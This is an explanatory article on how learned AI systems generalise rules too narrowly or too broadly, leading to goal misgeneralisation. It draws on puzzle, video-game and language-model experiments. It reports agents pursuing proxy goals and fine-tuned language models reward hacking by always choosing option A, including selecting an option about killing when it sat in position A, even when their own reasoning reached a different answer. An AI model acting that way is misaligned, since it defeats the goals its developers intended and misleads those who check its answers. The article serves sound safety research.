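# Narrow and broad generalisation in learned AI systems, and how it leads to wrong goals

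## What it means to learn a narrow or a broad rule

In machine learning, generalisation means applying what a system learned from its training examples to new cases. A spam filter, for example, learns from thousands of labelled messages and then sorts millions of new ones. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, and some cover far more cases beyond those examples than others.

AI safety researchers study whether a system learns a narrow or a broad rule because a rule of the wrong breadth can pass every check in training and still produce behaviour that nobody intended. If the rule determines what the system pursues, and not only how it sorts its inputs, the system can end up with the wrong goal. Researchers disagree about whether learned rules usually apply too broadly or stay tied to the circumstances of training.

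### Why examples never settle the rule

A *hypothesis* is a rule that a learner could adopt to explain its training examples. When two hypotheses both fit those examples, the narrower one applies to only some of the cases that the broader one covers.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a puzzle. Someone thinks of a set of whole numbers between 1 and 100 and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it. The set might be all the odd numbers in that range (50 members), the odd numbers from 3 to 19 (9 members), the primes from 3 to 19 (7 members), or just the four revealed numbers. Each set lies inside the one before it, so they run from broad to narrow.

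Any set that contains the four numbers is also a candidate. Each of the other 96 numbers can be in or out, so there are 2^96 such sets, roughly 8 × 10^28. Exactly half of them contain 7, so a learner with no preference among the sets has no more reason to accept 7 than to reject it. Further examples do not help, because each one shows only whether that particular number is in the set.

The *version space* is the set of hypotheses consistent with the examples. Its most specific boundary consists of the narrowest hypotheses that include every positive example, which here means the bare list of four numbers. Its most general boundary consists of the broadest hypotheses that exclude every negative example, which among the four candidates above means "all odd numbers". New examples move the boundaries towards each other. Learning that 9 belongs would rule out the bare list and the primes, and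 learning that 21 does not belong would rule out "all odd numbers". Arbital's original puzzle also has the negative examples 4, 14 and 28, but these are all even, so they rule out none of the four candidates.

Every hypothesis in the version space fits the training data, so something else must determine which one a learner picks. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes the learner prefer one of these hypotheses over another. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli describe generalisation as a search through a vast space of possible concept definitions. They argue, crediting a 1980 paper by Mitchell, that a method that defines a concept from only some of its instances has to make an inductive leap, guided by its bias.

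Inductive bias, a learner's disposition to produce certain kinds of function, differs from statistical bias, the gap between its average prediction and the truth. Griffiths illustrates the difference in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases* with a simulation that fits three kinds of function to ten noisy points from a quadratic curve. Straight lines miss the bend. Eighth-degree polynomials pass close to every point, noise included, and their predictions vary widely from one sample of ten points to the next. Quadratics do best. The straight-line learner has a large statistical bias here and would have none if the truth were a line, but its inductive bias towards straight lines is the same in both cases. When Griffiths repeats the simulation with 100 points, the eighth-degree polynomials' predictions no longer vary widely. More data can make up for a weak inductive bias,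 at least over the range from which the data come.

A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, from how training sets and adjusts its weights, and from the effects of any earlier training. Fitting the training data does little to determine which rule the network learns. Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT, points out that a network can often fit a collection of cat and dog pictures even when the labels have been assigned at random. A network that flexible could in principle behave like what Isola calls a filing cabinet, which stores each training pair and can't handle any other input. In practice networks do generalise, and the architecture partly determines how. Isola gives the example of a network that turns line drawings into pictures of cats. It learned a rule he summarises as "When I see an oval, draw an eye". He attributes this rule to the bias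 of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, towards simple, modular processing. The rule is broad because it doesn't require the drawing to be of a cat.

Language models have inductive biases too. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses two. Information locality is a preference for patterns in which words that predict each other are close together. Low sensitivity is a preference for functions whose output seldom changes when one small part of the input does. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which models found every tested "impossible" variant of English harder to learn than English itself, so some of these biases match the structure of human language. The paper does not claim that models share all their biases with people. The rule that looks obvious to a person inspecting a training set may therefore not be the one the model learns.

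### The size principle

A learner with no built-in preference for narrow rules can still come to favour them if it makes a certain assumption about where its examples came from.

Suppose that whoever revealed 3, 5, 13 and 19 picked them at random from the set itself. If the set were all odd numbers up to 100, the chance that all four picks landed at 19 or below would be (10/50)^4, or 1 in 625. The broad rule is still possible, but it makes the examples a suspicious coincidence. The size principle puts a figure on this. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, take it from work by Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001). If a learner sees *n* examples, each drawn independently and uniformly from the concept, then a hypothesis that contains all of them has likelihood

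(1/size)^*n*

and a hypothesis that leaves out any of them has likelihood zero. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies this likelihood by the hypothesis's prior probability, its plausibility before any examples, to get its relative plausibility afterwards. The table applies this to the four candidates, with equal priors and no other hypotheses in play.

| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood of the four examples | Probability afterwards |
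|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 0.004% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 | 3.4% |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 | 9.3% |
| 3, 5, 13 and 19 only | 4 | 1 in 256 | 87.3% |

Four examples favour the 9-member rule over the 50-member rule by (50/9)^4, or about 950 to 1. Each further example from the same range multiplies that ratio by 5.6. To judge a new number, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include it. So 7 has a 13% chance of belonging, 9 has about 3%, and 21, which only the broadest rule includes, has 0.004%.

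Equal priors are unrealistic, since few people would initially find the bare list as plausible as "all odd numbers". Suppose a learner gives "all odd numbers" the same prior as the whole family of rules of the form "odd numbers from *a* to *b*", with 100 possible values for each end point. Each rule in that family, including "from 3 to 19", then starts out 10,000 times less probable than the plain rule. After four examples the plain rule is still about 10 times as probable as "from 3 to 19". After five it is less than twice as probable, and after six the narrower rule is more probable. A prior favouring a broad, simple rule can thus outweigh a handful of examples, but not many more under this kind of sampling.

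### When the pressure towards narrow rules disappears

All of that depends on the examples having been drawn from the concept, an assumption known as *strong sampling*. Under *weak sampling*, somebody chooses the inputs for reasons unconnected with the concept, and a teacher then labels each one. Suppose a visitor asks about 3, 5, 13 and 19 and hears "yes" each time. Then 21 is missing from the list only because nobody asked about it. Every hypothesis that agrees with the labels has a likelihood of 1, whatever its size, so the 950 to 1 advantage shrinks to 1 to 1. The learner with the 10,000 to 1 prior keeps those odds however many examples it sees, unless somebody asks about a number like 21 and hears "no".

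People respond to the difference, at least in the laboratory. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths (2016) taught adults an artificial language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in a second order, which was grammatical for most of the other verbs. They told some participants that the grammatical sentences came from an adult speaker of the language. Others guessed whether each of the same sentences was grammatical and received feedback. The first group overwhelmingly judged the missing combination ungrammatical, while most of the second group accepted it. The effect is less reliable in other tasks. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling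 explicit, though not consistently.

Machine learning has a close counterpart to this contrast. A generative model learns the probability distribution from which its data came, so it can treat the absence of something as evidence. A discriminative model learns only which label or answer goes with which input. Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, trained one of each on a similar artificial language. The generative model rejected the missing combination of verb and word order. The discriminative model, a logistic regression, accepted it, generalising broadly because of how it represented sentences. It had a separate weight for that exact combination, but with no data the weight stayed at zero. Its answer therefore depended on the weights for the verb and for the word order, which were both positive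 because the model had seen the word order in 27 grammatical sentences and 3 ungrammatical ones, and the verb in 18 grammatical sentences and 6 ungrammatical ones.

Training a chatbot on answers to given prompts looks more like the discriminative case. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) defines an idealised learner for such training as one that reproduces the probability of each response in the dataset given its prompt. The definition places no condition on prompts outside the dataset. If every prompt in a training set is about medicine, the objective does not account for the absence of prompts about cookery or law. A model that gives the trained style of answer only to medical questions therefore gets the same score as one that gives it to every question.

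The parallel has limits. The model does learn the distribution that the responses come from, so it will end up giving low probability to a kind of answer for a given prompt if that kind never follows the prompt in the data. A language model also learns to predict prompts when developers first train it on raw text. That gives it information about which prompts are common, but the learner's prior still determines how a newly trained behaviour extends to an unusual kind of prompt. One candidate for the prior is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn functions that have short descriptions.

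A trained model might still reason about how examples were sampled when they appear in its prompt. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this with a version of the number puzzle, in which five language models saw up to four numbers and judged whether others belonged with them. Given only the task, the models mostly did not favour the smallest rule more strongly as they saw more examples. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered "yes" to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o could identify the relevant properties of numbers almost perfectly, yet it improved only marginally with more examples. Its answers came close to people's once the prompt listed the properties of each number, so it had the knowledge that the narrow inference requires but did not use it without that help. These models are now old, and learning from examples in a prompt is different from training on them.

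### Breadth over situations and breadth over outcomes

The breadth of a rule that sorts numbers is how many numbers it accepts. A system that acts has two separate kinds of breadth. *Breadth over situations* is the range of situations in which a behaviour appears, and *breadth over outcomes* is the range of outcomes that count as meeting a goal.

A coding assistant might be rewarded in training whenever its program passes its tests. Its learned behaviour is narrow over situations if it tries to pass tests only in programming sessions like those in training, and broad if it develops a general drive to satisfy whatever check is at hand, including in spreadsheets, essays and negotiations. Its goal is narrow over outcomes if only working programs satisfy it, and broad if a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers does too. These two kinds of breadth can vary independently.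 An assistant that cheated on tests in one programming language and nowhere else would have behaviour that is narrow over situations and a goal that is broad over outcomes.

Arbital's central example is a powerful AI system that has to make a burrito and has learned what a burrito is from five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may well count a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a burrito, since none of the negative examples was poisonous. Adding a burrito with that toxin to the negative examples would rule out that poison, but perhaps not ricin. Arbital suggests using a conservative concept, which is simple but includes as few things as possible.

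A broad rule about which outcomes meet a goal poses a particular risk in a system that searches for the best way to meet that goal. A classifier with an overly broad idea of a burrito makes mistakes only on the odd objects people happen to show it. A system that plans can seek out or build such an object if it scores highest or takes the fewest resources. Arbital gives the older example of an AI trained on smiling faces that fills the available space with microscopic smiley faces, because far more of them fit.

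### Errors in both directions

*Overgeneralisation* means applying a learned rule to cases where the intended rule does not apply. Hsu and Griffiths use the English verbs *give* and *donate* as an example. A learner who knows that both "I gave the hat to her" and "I gave her the hat" are correct may wrongly produce "I donated the shop a hat". *Undergeneralisation* means failing to apply a learned rule to cases where the intended rule does apply, and Isola's filing cabinet is the extreme form. In the number puzzle, a learner that settles on "all odd numbers" when the intended set is the primes from 3 to 19 wrongly accepts 43 numbers. If the intended set is all odd numbers and the learner settles on the primes from 3 to 19, it wrongly rejects the same 43.

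A rule can also be too broad and too narrow at once, which is a *crossing* case. Suppose the intended set is all 25 primes up to 100 and the learner settles on the odd numbers from 3 to 19. Both rules accept 3, 5, 13 and 19, but the learner wrongly accepts 9 and 15 and wrongly rejects 2 and the 17 primes from 23 upwards. Neither set contains the other, so calling the learned rule just too broad or just too narrow would miss part of the error. Neither narrowing nor broadening the rule would fix both parts. A narrower rule could exclude 9 and 15 but would never recover 23, and broadening the rule to all odd numbers would recover 23 but also admit 21, 25 and many more.

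### When the difference shows

These errors cannot be seen on the training examples, because every hypothesis in the version space gets those right. They appear under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. The introductory AI safety website AISafety.info gives an example. Someone records their energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The result is passable between the points, and more frequent records would improve it. Beyond the points, it predicts that energy falls without end. No amount of data would fix this, because extending a straight line cannot produce a daily cycle.

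For a system that pursues goals, the corresponding failure is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system trained with correct feedback stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. In an ordinary breakdown, by contrast, the system stops working when conditions change. The unintended goal is often a *proxy goal*, which matches the intended goal throughout training but can differ from it elsewhere.

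Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of training. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The developers' choice of tasks and the system's own actions determine which situations it encounters, so there is little reason to expect these to be a fair sample of the situations where the intended goal applies. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It is useful for studying how broadly a model generalises, because an experimenter can confine the new examples to one narrow domain and then test the model on others.

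Experiments of that kind revealed *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad answers in one narrow domain. A learner that assumed strong sampling would be unlikely to learn such a broad rule. If the rule were to answer badly everywhere, thousands of examples drawn from it would be very unlikely to all be about medicine. A learner that only matches answers to prompts does not treat the choice of prompts as evidence, so the absence of other topics does not count against the broad rule.

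## Experiments in which a trained system pursues the wrong goal

Most of the clear demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation come from small video games and puzzles, where researchers control exactly which rules fit the training data. The feedback in these cases is correct, whereas in *specification gaming* a system exploits a mistake in what its designers reward. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*.

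### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate a wrong goal from an ordinary breakdown by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. On the "agent" explanation, the system chooses actions that maximise some reward, not necessarily the one used in training. On the "device" explanation, it follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does, with no goal behind it. For a trajectory τ, the record of one run, they calculate

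p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · p(d)

where the sums run over possible reward functions *R* and possible devices *d*, each weighted by its prior probability. A system shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average higher than p_device.

Langosco and colleagues checked this on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The agent explanation was more than 99.9% probable for paths that led straight to the goal's former location, and 7% probable for paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for their video games they instead proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour, and in one game they tested it against a rival goal.

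*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. In the paper's terms, a system is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The system does not have to represent the goal internally or want anything.

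The definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a delivery robot goes to the old depot because it cannot climb the stairs to the new one. Its behaviour looks goal-directed and earns low reward, so the behaviour meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because the robot could not have done what its designers intended.

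How low a reward has to be to count as harmful is also unsettled. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that theoretical work often compares performance with the best possible result, which doesn't distinguish a mildly disappointing system from a harmful one. They call performance detrimental when it is worse than not deploying the system at all. By that standard, an agent that keeps collecting penalties does harm, but one that only runs past a coin does not.

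Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that correct feedback alone cannot rule out a wrong goal. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that leads to very different behaviour elsewhere. If the training method can produce any system that performs optimally in training, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The lemma proves only that this can happen, and the learner's inductive bias determines whether it does, as in the number puzzle.

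### When a proxy is likely to win

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the system to learn skills that still work in new situations. Otherwise, it tends to memorise sequences of actions and fail when the situation changes. Second, there must be a proxy goal the system could learn instead of the intended one. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because real problems usually demand varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Even when both conditions hold, a system may learn the intended goal.

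They give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn. It may depend on simpler features, or on features that the network's inductive bias favours. It may also be denser, meaning the system achieves it more often and so has more opportunities to learn from success. Their example is evolution, which selected people for reproductive success, but people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

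### Goals that cross the intended one

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin gave a reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

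The agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to move right. A separate part of the system, the *critic*, estimates how much reward will follow from each position and guides the agent's training. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest just to the left of the wall, so the same training had produced two different proxies within one system.

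"Go right" is neither broader nor narrower than "get the coin", so this is a crossing case. The two goals agree when the coin is at the right-hand end of the level. When it isn't, reaching the end wall counts as success under the learned goal, "go right", even though no coin is there, and getting a coin in the middle of the level doesn't count.

Agents pursued the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and a larger share helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far the coin could be from the end. Spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins placed anywhere. In levels like these, an agent that only runs to the end can miss the reward, so "go right" no longer fits all the feedback.

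The 2% figure does not hold for every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar maze games and varied the share of levels in which pursuing the proxy could reduce the agent's reward. Standard training kept producing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games, while about 1% was enough in the third. If the reward for a level runs from 0 to 1 and the goals conflict in 1% of levels, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct the wrong goal. Researchers have tried other remedies, including minimax regret training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, and concept extrapolation, which Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues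 (2023) apply to the coin game in *CoinRun*.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top-right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, and gradually enlarged the region. The agent generalised better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. This surprised them because the corner was already an imperfect guide in training.

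A system can learn a wrong goal alongside the right one. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these networks, which had been trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of how far the cheese was from the corner and from the decision point predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy, and the network's pursuit of cheese depended partly on how close the cheese looked. They also found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. By changing one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network, they could often send the agent towards a place they chose. The network had learned to seek cheese but undergeneralised,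 doing so in too few situations and heading for the corner in many of the others.

In Langosco and colleagues' other maze experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location played no part. They tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding runs in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. How to classify this depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted lines of any colour, "go to yellow things" includes objects that aren't lines and leaves out lines that aren't yellow. If they wanted only yellow lines, it is too broad, and if they wanted yellow things, the agent did nothing wrong. The test also shows only that the agent preferred the gem, and it might have gone to the red line if there had been nothing else.

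Even "yellow" may be the wrong description of what the agent learned. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and gave 100 of them a choice between a yellow gem and a green line. Many went for the line and others for the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the preference mainly to the colour channel that each agent happened to rely on. In a follow-up test on black backgrounds, however, a measure of which channel an agent favoured accounted for only 56% of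 the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to a red line. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than colour in their mazes.

### Behaviour that spreads to too many situations

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 board. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

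The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on short episodes does well whether it prefers shields only when there are monsters or all the time. In the longer test, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which the 25-step agent went on collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The 100-step agent, which had encountered boards without monsters in training, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

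The rule "always prefer shields" applies wherever the intended rule favours shields and also on boards without monsters, so it is an overgeneralisation. Overgeneralisation can also be partial, as with the 25-step agent, whose behaviour fell between the two rules, with fewer shields and more apples than "always prefer shields" would produce.

In Monster Gridworld the agent itself causes the distribution shift by getting rid of the monsters. An agent also causes the shift in another of Shah and colleagues' games, where it earns a point for each tree it chops and learns continuously as it plays. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. By the game's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was still clumsy, trees were plentiful and chopping faster always earned more points. Once it became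 skilled, it applied this rule too broadly and kept chopping as fast as possible when trees were scarce. It cleared nearly all the boards of trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewards it for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The habit of collecting keys had become too broad, and they suggest that the agent may have learned it because it found keys more often than it opened chests. In some runs the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory and left the remaining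 chests shut. Those runs are crossing cases, since the agent pursued useless keys and also neglected the chests.

A model can overgeneralise without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Every example had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. Gopher then asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fit the rule "ask for any unknown value" and also the broader rule "ask at least one question before answering". According to the prompt's introduction, the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values, but none of the examples showed it answering straight away.

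The researchers designed those tests, but they came across another failure in an agent from earlier DeepMind research. That agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, so following the partner was a good strategy. The researchers then introduced a partner that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe the penalties. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary loss of ability.

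How we classify this case depends on whether we describe the agent's behaviour or its goal. The behaviour "follow any partner" is broader than "follow a partner that knows the way". But the goal "stay with the partner" is neither broader nor narrower than "visit the spheres in the right order", because an agent can achieve either one without the other.

None of these systems merely undergeneralised, largely because the definitions exclude such cases. If an agent stopped pursuing coins in unfamiliar levels and its behaviour fit no other goal, that would count as a capability failure. The experiments therefore cannot show that learned rules are more often too broad than too narrow. They also provide little evidence of how often trained systems pursue wrong goals, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display this problem.

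### Language models that learn to answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, created a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into multiple-choice questions with four options. They used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,266 of these questions. The correct answer was always option A in the biased version of the training, but could be in any position in the control version, which used the same questions. Models earned reward for choosing the correct option and using the required format, regardless of their written reasoning. The test used 135 new questions, with the correct answers in random positions.

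After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 99% of the test questions and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. After control training, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. For Llama 3.1-8B, the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94% and accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy and did not develop a strong bias towards A.

Every reward in the biased training was correct, but a model could earn more reward by always choosing A than by solving the problems. A model that can solve 67% of the problems gets 67% of the available reward for correct answers by solving them, and all of it by choosing A. A model that can solve nearly all of them has little to gain from the shortcut, which may partly explain why the larger Qwen models resisted it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B adopted the shortcut with only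 about 18 percentage points to gain.

A fall in accuracy could also mean that a model had forgotten how to do mathematics, which would not meet Shah and colleagues' definition. Mishra and colleagues therefore counted the questions on which the model's written reasoning reached the correct answer but the model selected a wrong option. In one example, a biased Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but chose option A, which was 3 dollars. The researchers measured this mismatch with a strict check on the final number in the reasoning and with a second language model used as a judge.

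| Model | Number check, control | Number check, biased | Judge, control | Judge, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two measures differ considerably on the size of the effect, but both rise sharply for the three models in the middle of this range. Those models could still solve many of the problems they answered wrongly, which is good evidence that they were pursuing a wrong goal rather than that they had lost an ability. The evidence is much weaker for the smallest model, whose mismatches rose on one measure and fell on the other.

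"Choose A" and "choose the correct option" agree only when A is correct. The learned rule also applied across a broad range of situations. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology, logic and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average after biased training, compared with 27% after control training. Mishra and colleagues also asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer a position, not violence. Most of the larger Qwen and Llama models almost never chose the harmful option. The researchers treat both tests as only indicative, because one has just 50 questions and the other a single prompt.

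They then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with the correct answer in varying positions. Some soon went back to solving the problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's mismatch rate fell to 0.7%, which fits Shah and colleagues' idea of a capability that a little tuning can bring out. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered less fully. In two of its three training runs, it still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. It also still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

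## The view that learners favour broad rules because they are simpler

Mishra and colleagues' small Qwen model tended to choose option A outside mathematics too, although the rule "choose A in mathematics questions" would have earned the same reward. Unlike "choose A", that narrower rule requires a network to detect whether a question is about mathematics and make its answer depend on the result.

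On this view, learners favour broad rules because a restriction is an extra part of a rule, and the network has to use some of its weights to represent it. If the training data contain no cases outside the restriction, representing it does not improve the fit. For example, a model fine-tuned on thousands of bad answers to medical questions can fit them all with the rule "answer badly". Adding "only in medical questions" would use more weights without improving the fit. The view therefore implies that we should expect emergent misalignment from a learner that prefers simple rules, and that narrow learning is what needs a special explanation.

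### What a restriction costs

Suppose we set all of a network's weights at random, record which function it computes, and repeat this many millions of times. The share of trials that produce a function *f* is its prior probability, P(*f*). The idea that this probability strongly favours simple functions goes back to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives the relationship as

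P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(*f*))

where K(*f*) is the function's complexity, *a* is a constant that depends on the network, and ≲ means "roughly at most". If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit on a function's probability, so a restriction that takes 10 bits to describe lowers it about a thousandfold. Ideally, K would be the length of the shortest program that produces the function. Nobody can compute that in general, so researchers use substitutes, such as how far a compression method can shorten the list of the function's outputs.

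Mingard also built a small network in which it is easy to see how much complexity a restriction adds. Its inputs are yes-or-no features, and its first-layer weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit turns on when every condition on its list is met, and the network answers "yes" if any unit is on. The network can also reverse all its answers. A function's complexity is the smallest number of conditions needed to express it in this form, and each condition takes one non-zero weight. By this measure, "always answer badly" has a complexity of zero, "answer badly if the question is medical" has a complexity of one, and "answer badly if the question is medical and the user is a patient" has a complexity of two.

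Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, strengthens the bias. In Mingard's network it multiplies a function's probability by approximately e^(−γK), where γ is the strength of the penalty, so each extra condition lowers the probability by the same factor. He trained the network on functions of seven binary inputs, showing it some of the 128 possible input combinations and testing it on the rest. For one function whose shortest form has 32 conditions, the network found a fairly simple solution without weight decay and exactly the shortest form with weight decay.

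A further experiment suggests that simplicity bias is a cause of good generalisation. Mingard trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and varied how widely their starting weights were spread. A wide spread weakens the bias, pushing *a* below 1. Networks with either spread could fit the training data perfectly, but when the target function was simple, those with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs. The effect was large because the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. When *a* is 1, the probability of each function falls fast enough to offset this growth. When *a* is lower, complex functions are more probable in total, even though each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one.

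The same counting limits how much simplicity favours a broad rule. Suppose that 1,024 different restrictions fit the training data, that each takes 10 bits to describe, and that the formula holds exactly. If *a* is 1, the unrestricted rule is 1,024 times as probable as any one restricted rule, but only as probable as all of them together. If *a* is 0.5, the unrestricted rule is 32 times as probable as any one restricted rule, but the restricted rules together are 32 times as probable as the unrestricted one. A learner can therefore be more likely to learn the broad rule than any particular narrow one, and still be likely to learn some narrow rule.

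These results also come from networks that start with random weights. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), P(*f*) should tell us about trained networks only if training approximates Bayesian inference well enough. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, so what matters is how much a restriction adds to what the model already represents. Experiments on randomly initialised networks do not measure that.

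### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

A preference for simplicity can do more than break ties. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use *singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, to show how a simple solution can win even when it fits the data less well. For each region of possible weights around a solution, the theory gives a quantity called the free energy, which is approximately

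*n*L + λ log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss (its error per example) and log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability after training.

λ is the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set. If the data determine all *d* of a network's weights, λ is *d*/2. Each direction in which the weights can move without affecting the fit lowers λ, as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains. A solution is simple in this sense if its λ is low, however many weights the network has.

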